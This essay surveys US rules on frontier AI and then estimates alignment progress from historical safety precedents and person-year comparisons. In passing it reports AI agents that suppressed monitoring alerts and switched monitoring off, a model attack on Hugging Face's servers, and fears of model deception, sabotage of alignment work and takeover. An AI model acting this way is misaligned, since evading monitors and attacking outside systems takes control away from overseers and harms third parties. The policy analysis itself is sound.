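No American law requires a developer to get a licence before releasing an AI model. Three states have instead passed laws that mainly require the largest developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

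New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers above the same revenue threshold. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it requires large developers to have annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state.

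These laws let companies decide how much safety to promise. The fines are also small, since even a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. The publicity may matter more, because journalists, investors and prosecutors can compare a published framework with the company's conduct.

SB 53 also requires developers to report few near misses, the kind of incident from which airlines learned so much. A developer must report losing control of a model if somebody is killed or injured. If nobody is hurt, it must report the incident only if the model deceived it in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and did so outside a test designed to provoke deception. A model's attack on another company's servers may not have to be reported if it injures nobody.

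### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

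The accord contains specific promises. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that on 3 December the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 they would write standards for their internal controls and form independent committees to review whether they are keeping to the accord.

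Nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, and the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so a company that misses a date breaks its promise without breaking the law. If companies can choose their own auditors, they may look for lenient ones, as European software makers did when they chose their security evaluators.

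### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on advanced AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
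| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires approval before a company releases a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act is closest to how governments regulate reactors. It would have evaluators test models before a company uses them internally, as well as before release, so it could cover dangers that customers never see. Its liability rule addresses harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

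The government could issue emergency orders to stop a dangerous model almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would be 32 times as long by then. Evaluators could then be applying their first standards to models very different from those Congress had in mind.

Attitudes in Congress toward overriding state AI laws have changed quickly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a June proposal that would have overridden them for three years. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three bills would have overridden stronger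 state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Without waiting for a federal law, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

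*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He argues that this makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law, and he wants a judge to order changes and make it give up any profits from these practices. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

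OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The Larsen case also depended on foreseeability. OpenAI's defence may therefore help Bonta, since it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every lab has identified it. But the defence also points to a weakness of lawsuits, which can change one company's conduct while its rivals carry on as before.

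Lawsuits are slow as well. California counties and cities sued lead paint manufacturers under public nuisance law in a case that began in 2000. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, long after the United States had banned the paint from homes. An early court order could make the OpenAI case more useful, but so far Bonta's claims are only allegations.

### Whether staff can report problems safely

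Regulators and courts often depend on employees to tell them what a company knows. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

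The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says he was told he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. According to their letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

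The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, and one of them is safety, since a leaked training method could help a less careful rival. But the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied partly on what OpenAI's researchers told them. If staff do not know which conversations the three lost their jobs over, they may tell the next investigators less than company policy allows.

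American pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA know in advance that the system protects them, except in cases of crimes and accidents. SB 53 gives some AI safety staff a similar assurance when they report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on them. Its list of protected recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR, even though they may understand the problem best.

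People outside a company can also protect employees who raise safety concerns. In January 1986, the engineer Allan McDonald refused to approve the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board. His employer, which made the booster rockets, demoted him after he told investigators about the engineers' warnings. After members of Congress threatened the company's contracts, the company put him in charge of redesigning the boosters. The redesigned boosters worked on all 110 of the shuttle's remaining flights.

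### Whether strong rules need a disaster

Many industries got strong rules only after people died. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested whether the medicine was safe, and no law required it to until Congress passed one the next year. In 1960 that law allowed Frances Kelsey, a government reviewer, to delay approval of thalidomide, a sedative that later turned out to cause severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed thousands of babies abroad, but the law helped keep the number relatively low in the United States, even though Congress had not foreseen this kind of disaster.

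The United States required licences for commercial nuclear reactors before it had any, partly because the bombing of Hiroshima had already shown how destructive nuclear reactions could be. Governments also agreed to limit CFCs before anyone could count the resulting deaths, though scientists had by then found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, supported the switch to substitutes partly because it had long been developing them. People can therefore act in advance, but it helps to have striking evidence and a major company that can profit from the change.

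Pessimists fear that an AI disaster might not prompt developers to apply what is known about safety. The first unmistakable disaster might be an AI takeover, which would be too large to learn from. Smaller disasters might be too ambiguous, so people could blame a bad sandbox, a criminal user or one careless company and leave the underlying problem in place.

The Hugging Face attack gives some support to the second fear. LeCun blamed poor sandboxes, Bonta blamed OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI described misalignment as a challenge for the whole industry. These explanations imply different remedies. Nielsen argues that societies have usually responded better to threats they expected to be worse, but he sees enormous barriers to agreement about superintelligence, including companies that spread doubt out of self-interest.

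But the attack did prompt action, even though nobody died. Within five months, California had sued and members of Congress had proposed bills much stronger than those of the summer. It is too early to say whether this will be enough.

### The case against early rules

Rules written before people understand a danger can require the wrong thing. American safety standards once required crash tests with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man, because most drivers did not wear belts. Manufacturers therefore fitted airbags that inflated with great force, and these killed some children and small adults in crashes they should have survived. By 2008 airbags had killed more than 290 people, although they had saved many thousands of others. Regulators began allowing gentler airbags in 1997.

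An AI law could have a similar flaw. SB 53 applies to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold may eventually be more dangerous than those the law was meant to cover. California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature has to act on its advice.

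Early rules can also favour established companies. A $10 million audit would cost 2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.02% for one that brings in $50 billion. Revenue thresholds protect start-ups from such costs, but they exempt a small company even if it builds a dangerous model.

A weak rule can suit a large company just as well. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. He also fears that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later.

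These are better arguments against detailed or permanent rules than against acting early. A duty to report incidents does not commit developers to any particular alignment method, and it gives lawmakers evidence for writing later rules. But reporting alone leaves a company free to ignore a remedy it knows about. To require the remedy, regulators would have to decide which alignment methods work, and they have far less evidence for that than they had for seat belts.

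## From the precedents to an estimate of alignment progress

Estimating a base rate for alignment requires deciding which precedents AI resembles, because aviation, cars, nuclear power, computer security and space probes suggest very different rates.

### Every case belongs to many classes

In June 2000, a month before the Concorde crash in Paris, a passenger could have estimated the risk of a fatal crash on Concorde from three accurate records. Jet airliners in general had about one fatal crash every million flights. Concorde had never had one. Supersonic airliners had had two, both involving the Soviet Tu-144, which made only 55 passenger flights. The passenger's flight belonged to all three classes, and nothing in the data showed which one to use.

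Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that part of it disappears once people accept that every probability depends on a condition. A flight can have one chance of crashing given that the aircraft is a jet and another given that it is a Concorde, without contradiction. But he concedes that this does not tell a passenger which probability to rely on when deciding whether to board.

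AI also belongs to many reference classes. It is a complicated machine, like an airliner, and it is software, like a web browser. A few companies sell it in fierce competition, as carmakers sell cars. If a superintelligence could take over, launching one would be a project with only one attempt. A forecaster can choose a narrower class to get closer matches, but it will contain fewer cases, and there are no past cases of superintelligent systems.

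### The case for using base rates

People who ignore base rates often make worse forecasts. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, find that decision makers tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces their best-known example. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, each member wrote down an estimate of how much longer the course would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months.

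Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later. The expert had known about the other teams but had not used that knowledge until Kahneman asked.

Large construction projects show the same bias. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Honest technical mistakes should have roughly cancelled out and become smaller as methods improved, so Flyvbjerg instead blames optimism and planners who deliberately understate costs to get their projects approved. An AI company predicting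 that its next model will be safe enough could likewise be too optimistic and deliberately understate the risks.

His remedy has three steps:

1. Find a class of past projects that is large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how often each outcome occurred in that class.
3. Use those frequencies to predict the outcome of the new project.

A planner with a $1 billion budget for a railway would start by expecting it to cost about $1.45 billion. The British government adopted this method for large transport projects in 2004.

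The method works best when a project is new to the people doing it but uses familiar technology, such as a city's first metro line. Flyvbjerg accepts that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past. Both limits apply to superintelligence. His findings are a good reason to distrust developers' own schedules for safety work, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that the work will succeed.

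### When a precedent is only an analogy

Forecasters call an estimate based on similar past cases the "outside view". *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommends dropping the term because people, including Kokotajlo, were using it for many other things, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts, or doubting a prediction because it sounded like science fiction. Studies had shown that using similar past cases improves forecasts, and people were giving these other methods the same credit without the same evidence.

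Kokotajlo suggests calling a comparison an "analogy" when the cases are few and the similarities weak. Yudkowsky has proposed a stricter test, which a new case passes if it differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another, as a new railway usually does. Superintelligence probably fails this test. Airliners, cars and reactors differ in many ways, but none of them can understand what its inspectors are looking for, as a superintelligence could.

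One reviewer replied that looking at similar cases had often improved their own predictions, and that Kokotajlo should only have asked people to explain what they meant. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his original version. The milder advice seems enough here. An analogy can alert forecasters to a danger they had overlooked, though they need other evidence to judge how likely it is. For example, the shared flood risk at Fukushima is a warning for anyone who plans to use several similar AI models as safeguards.

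Kokotajlo also criticises forecasters who combine several methods using weights chosen by intuition. People who average the precedents for AI do this too, and they usually start from a hand-picked list.

### What the usual list leaves out

Technologies that people still use are easier to remember than those they gave up. Aviation counts as a success because airliners became safe, but hydrogen airships carried passengers too. The British airship R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people, and the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, killing 36. Passenger airship services then ended. Helium does not burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the supply and would not sell it to Germany.

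Airships count as a failure if the question is whether safety engineering kept pace, but not if it is whether people avoided further deaths, which they did by abandoning the technology. A pessimist can cite this outcome as a reason to stop AI development, but it does not support an optimist's expectation that alignment work will succeed.

The usual list also leaves out harms that appear slowly. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that adding lead to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and doctors warned about exhaust fumes, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021. Crash statistics don't include any of the harm from those fumes, so even the history of cars looks better than it was. British inspectors documented the damage asbestos did to factory workers' lungs in 1930, and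 Britain finally banned it in 1999. People still die of cancers caused by asbestos they inhaled decades ago. An AI failure could also be slow, for example if people gradually handed over decisions they could no longer check.

Leaving out some precedents makes the record of safety engineering look worse than it is. Elisha Otis demonstrated a lift with an automatic safety brake in 1854, three years before the first commercial passenger lift opened. Few people cite lifts in arguments about AI, probably because no famous disaster made their safety a public issue.

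No list of precedents could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile the list. The absence of such a case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### Steam boilers as a check

Neither side makes much use of the safety record of steam boilers, so that record offers a small test of the usual list of precedents. A boiler holds water under pressure at well above its normal boiling point. If the metal gives way, much of the water turns to steam at once, which can destroy a building. Corrosion, poor iron, low water and jammed safety valves all caused explosions.

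High-pressure steam engines spread from about 1800. American laws of 1838 and 1852 covered steamboats but not factories. In 1866, businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded a company that insured boilers and, because it would have to pay for explosions, also inspected them. Strong general rules came much later. A boiler explosion at a Massachusetts shoe factory killed 58 people in 1905, and the state issued rules for building boilers two years later. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers completed a model code in 1914, which other states gradually adopted.

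In the decade before that code, the Hartford company counted roughly 400 to 550 boiler explosions a year in the United States, with between 200 and 400 deaths annually. From 1992 to 2001, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors recorded 127 deaths, or about 13 a year, even though its count also included other pressurised equipment. Annual deaths fell by more than 90% while the population tripled.

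The codes explain only part of the improvement, because factories also replaced steam engines with electric motors, which left fewer boilers near workers. The starting rate of explosions is also uncertain. Some histories of the code put it at 1,300 to 1,400 a year around 1910, far above the insurer's count.

Even so, boilers resemble cars more than airliners. Engineers eventually made them very safe, but the strongest rules came about a century after the danger became widespread. This case somewhat supports the middle view, in which safety work succeeds after a long delay and many deaths, although one extra case cannot correct a biased list.

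### A weighted example

The following figures are invented to show how a weighted average works. Each weight represents how closely a forecaster thinks AI resembles a precedent. Each probability is the forecaster's estimate that alignment methods would be good enough in time if AI did resemble that precedent.

| Precedent | Weight | Chance that safety suffices in time | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
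| Aviation | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Cars | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Nuclear power | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| Computer security | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Projects with one attempt | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| **Average** | | | **62%** |

Suppose the forecaster decides that AI is less like an airliner and more like software under attack, and moves 20 points of weight from aviation to computer security. The average falls by 0.2 × (90 − 20), or 14 points, to 48%. If there is an 80% chance that developers build AI able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that it causes one if alignment is inadequate, the risk of catastrophe rises from about 15% to 21%.

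The facts about aviation and computer security stayed the same. To get the same result by revising the history of aviation, the forecaster would have to lower aviation's chance from 90% to 43%. Depending on the weights, the average of these five chances can be anywhere from 20% to 90%. Adding boilers, with a tenth of the total weight and a 60% chance, would barely change the original average.

The average depends mostly on the weights, which people base on their opinions about AI rather than on history. These include opinions about whether a misaligned system would act as an opponent and whether lessons carry over to stronger models. Optimists and pessimists disagree about these questions, so each person's average mostly reflects the view of AI they started with. The chances also involve judgement, but people can at least check them against the historical record.

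The result changes much more if success must also come before any critical try. The forecaster must then estimate how likely each field was to get safety right before its first serious failure, treating that failure as final. These figures are also invented.

| Precedent | Weight | Chance of success before a critical try | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Cars | 20% | 5% | 1% |
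| Nuclear power | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Computer security | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Projects with one attempt | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| **Average** | | | **18%** |

Moving 20 points of weight from aviation to computer security now lowers the average by only one point, because people in both fields learned from early failures. Moving them to projects with one attempt instead raises the average to 26%. These projects are the precedents pessimists favour, but they are now the most hopeful ones, because their engineers knew they had to succeed the first time, and the Viking landers and Apollo 11 did.

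Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of involving a critical try would average 62% and 18% to get 40%. That opinion about AI changes the result more than the disagreement over aviation and computer security does.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Another approach is to estimate how hard alignment is and compare that with the time available. Chris Olah's scale of difficulty has five labels: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP, and impossible. Olah drew curves on it to show how likely different groups think each level is. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, which expands the scale, explains that researchers can raise the chance of a good outcome by solving progressively harder versions of the problem. Even work that would be enough only if alignment is easy is useful, because alignment may turn out to be easy.

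In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger places his own view close to the curve for Anthropic. He thinks it very possible that alignment is about as hard as the Apollo program. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

The labels are vague, and Roger Dearnaley tries to measure them in person-years of full-time work in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026). Dearnaley, who has followed the field since 2009, had AI models produce most of the estimates.

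| Work | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | About 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 1903–1972 | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, so far | Since 1971 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | Since 2001 | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley then compares how far each field had progressed after a similar amount of work. Steam-engine safety reached 3,600 person-years around 1870, when engineers had good safety valves and regular inspections but still had most of the detailed work to do. It reached 27,000 person-years sometime after 1895, when the work was nearly finished or already done. Rocketry reached the same totals in 1945 and 1954. By 1954, American engineers had a missile that could fly about 200 miles, and few people expected a Moon landing within decades.

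He judges that alignment is less complete than steam-engine safety was at that stage, but further along than rocketry. He therefore expects alignment to take more work than the steam engine and less than Apollo. He rules out "trivial" because alignment remains unfinished after thousands of person-years of work.

### Problems with measuring difficulty in person-years

The estimates are very rough. ChatGPT's figures for alignment were often much higher than Claude's, and Dearnaley found no clear reason for this. He considered whether one of the models was deliberately giving a bad answer. He combined the lowest and highest figures, which differ more than sevenfold.

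At least one steam figure also looks too low. The largest part of the steam total is 10,000–20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, which Dearnaley bases on 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years. That comes to 22,500 to 67,500 person-years. Dearnaley's lower estimate could be right if there were far fewer inspectors in the early years. If not, steam-engine safety took 25,000 to 77,000 person-years, and alignment has further to go to match that.

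The comparison also counts only safety work for steam engines but all of rocketry for Apollo, partly because safety work on rockets is hard to separate from the rest and partly to keep the labels far apart. Counting only safety work on rockets would bring Apollo closer to the steam engine.

One commenter on *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* objected that a researcher today achieves more in a year than one in the nineteenth century because of better tools and faster communication. Dearnaley replied that he bases his estimate of how much alignment work is finished mainly on the past five years, so it already reflects modern productivity. This answers the objection to his forecast of future progress, but his comparison with steam engines still treats a year of work in 1850 as equal to one in 2025.

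The scale may not measure effort. In the comments on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, one reader took it to mean total effort, while another thought the steam-engine label meant that today's methods would keep working on stronger models. Michael Dickens's own objection, that steam engineers could learn from failures, is about a kind of difficulty that person-years don't measure.

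If the scale measures effort, P versus NP is the label that fits worst. Dearnaley guesses that a solution might take 6,000 to 60,000 person-years, about as much as steam-engine safety and far less than Apollo. P versus NP belongs among the harder labels only if those labels describe problems that need a new idea, which more money and staff may not produce. Dearnaley doubts that alignment is like that. He thinks safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and correcting faults, and he expects AI to be more like aviation or nuclear power than cryptography, which is itself a choice of reference class.

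P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. But Dearnaley notes that AI help with coding and mathematics is growing rapidly, and person-years are a poor guide to how soon a problem will be solved if AI can do much of the work.

### When alignment might be finished

Dearnaley guesses that alignment is about 10% finished, or perhaps 20% if AI can take over the more routine work. He estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year and would like it to grow by 50%. The table extends his calculation on the assumption that progress is proportional to total person-years.

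| Share finished now | Years to finish at 20% growth | Years to finish at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 9 |
| 10% | 13 | 8 |
| 20% | 9 | 6 |

Dearnaley assumes that people have perhaps 5 to 20 years, and concludes that the field is probably not on course to finish in time. Faster growth would help, but the result also depends heavily on his estimate of the share already finished, which he calls a gut feeling. AIs that do research could shorten all these periods. He welcomes their help but would not trust them to finish the work unsupervised, because a misaligned model might sabotage it.
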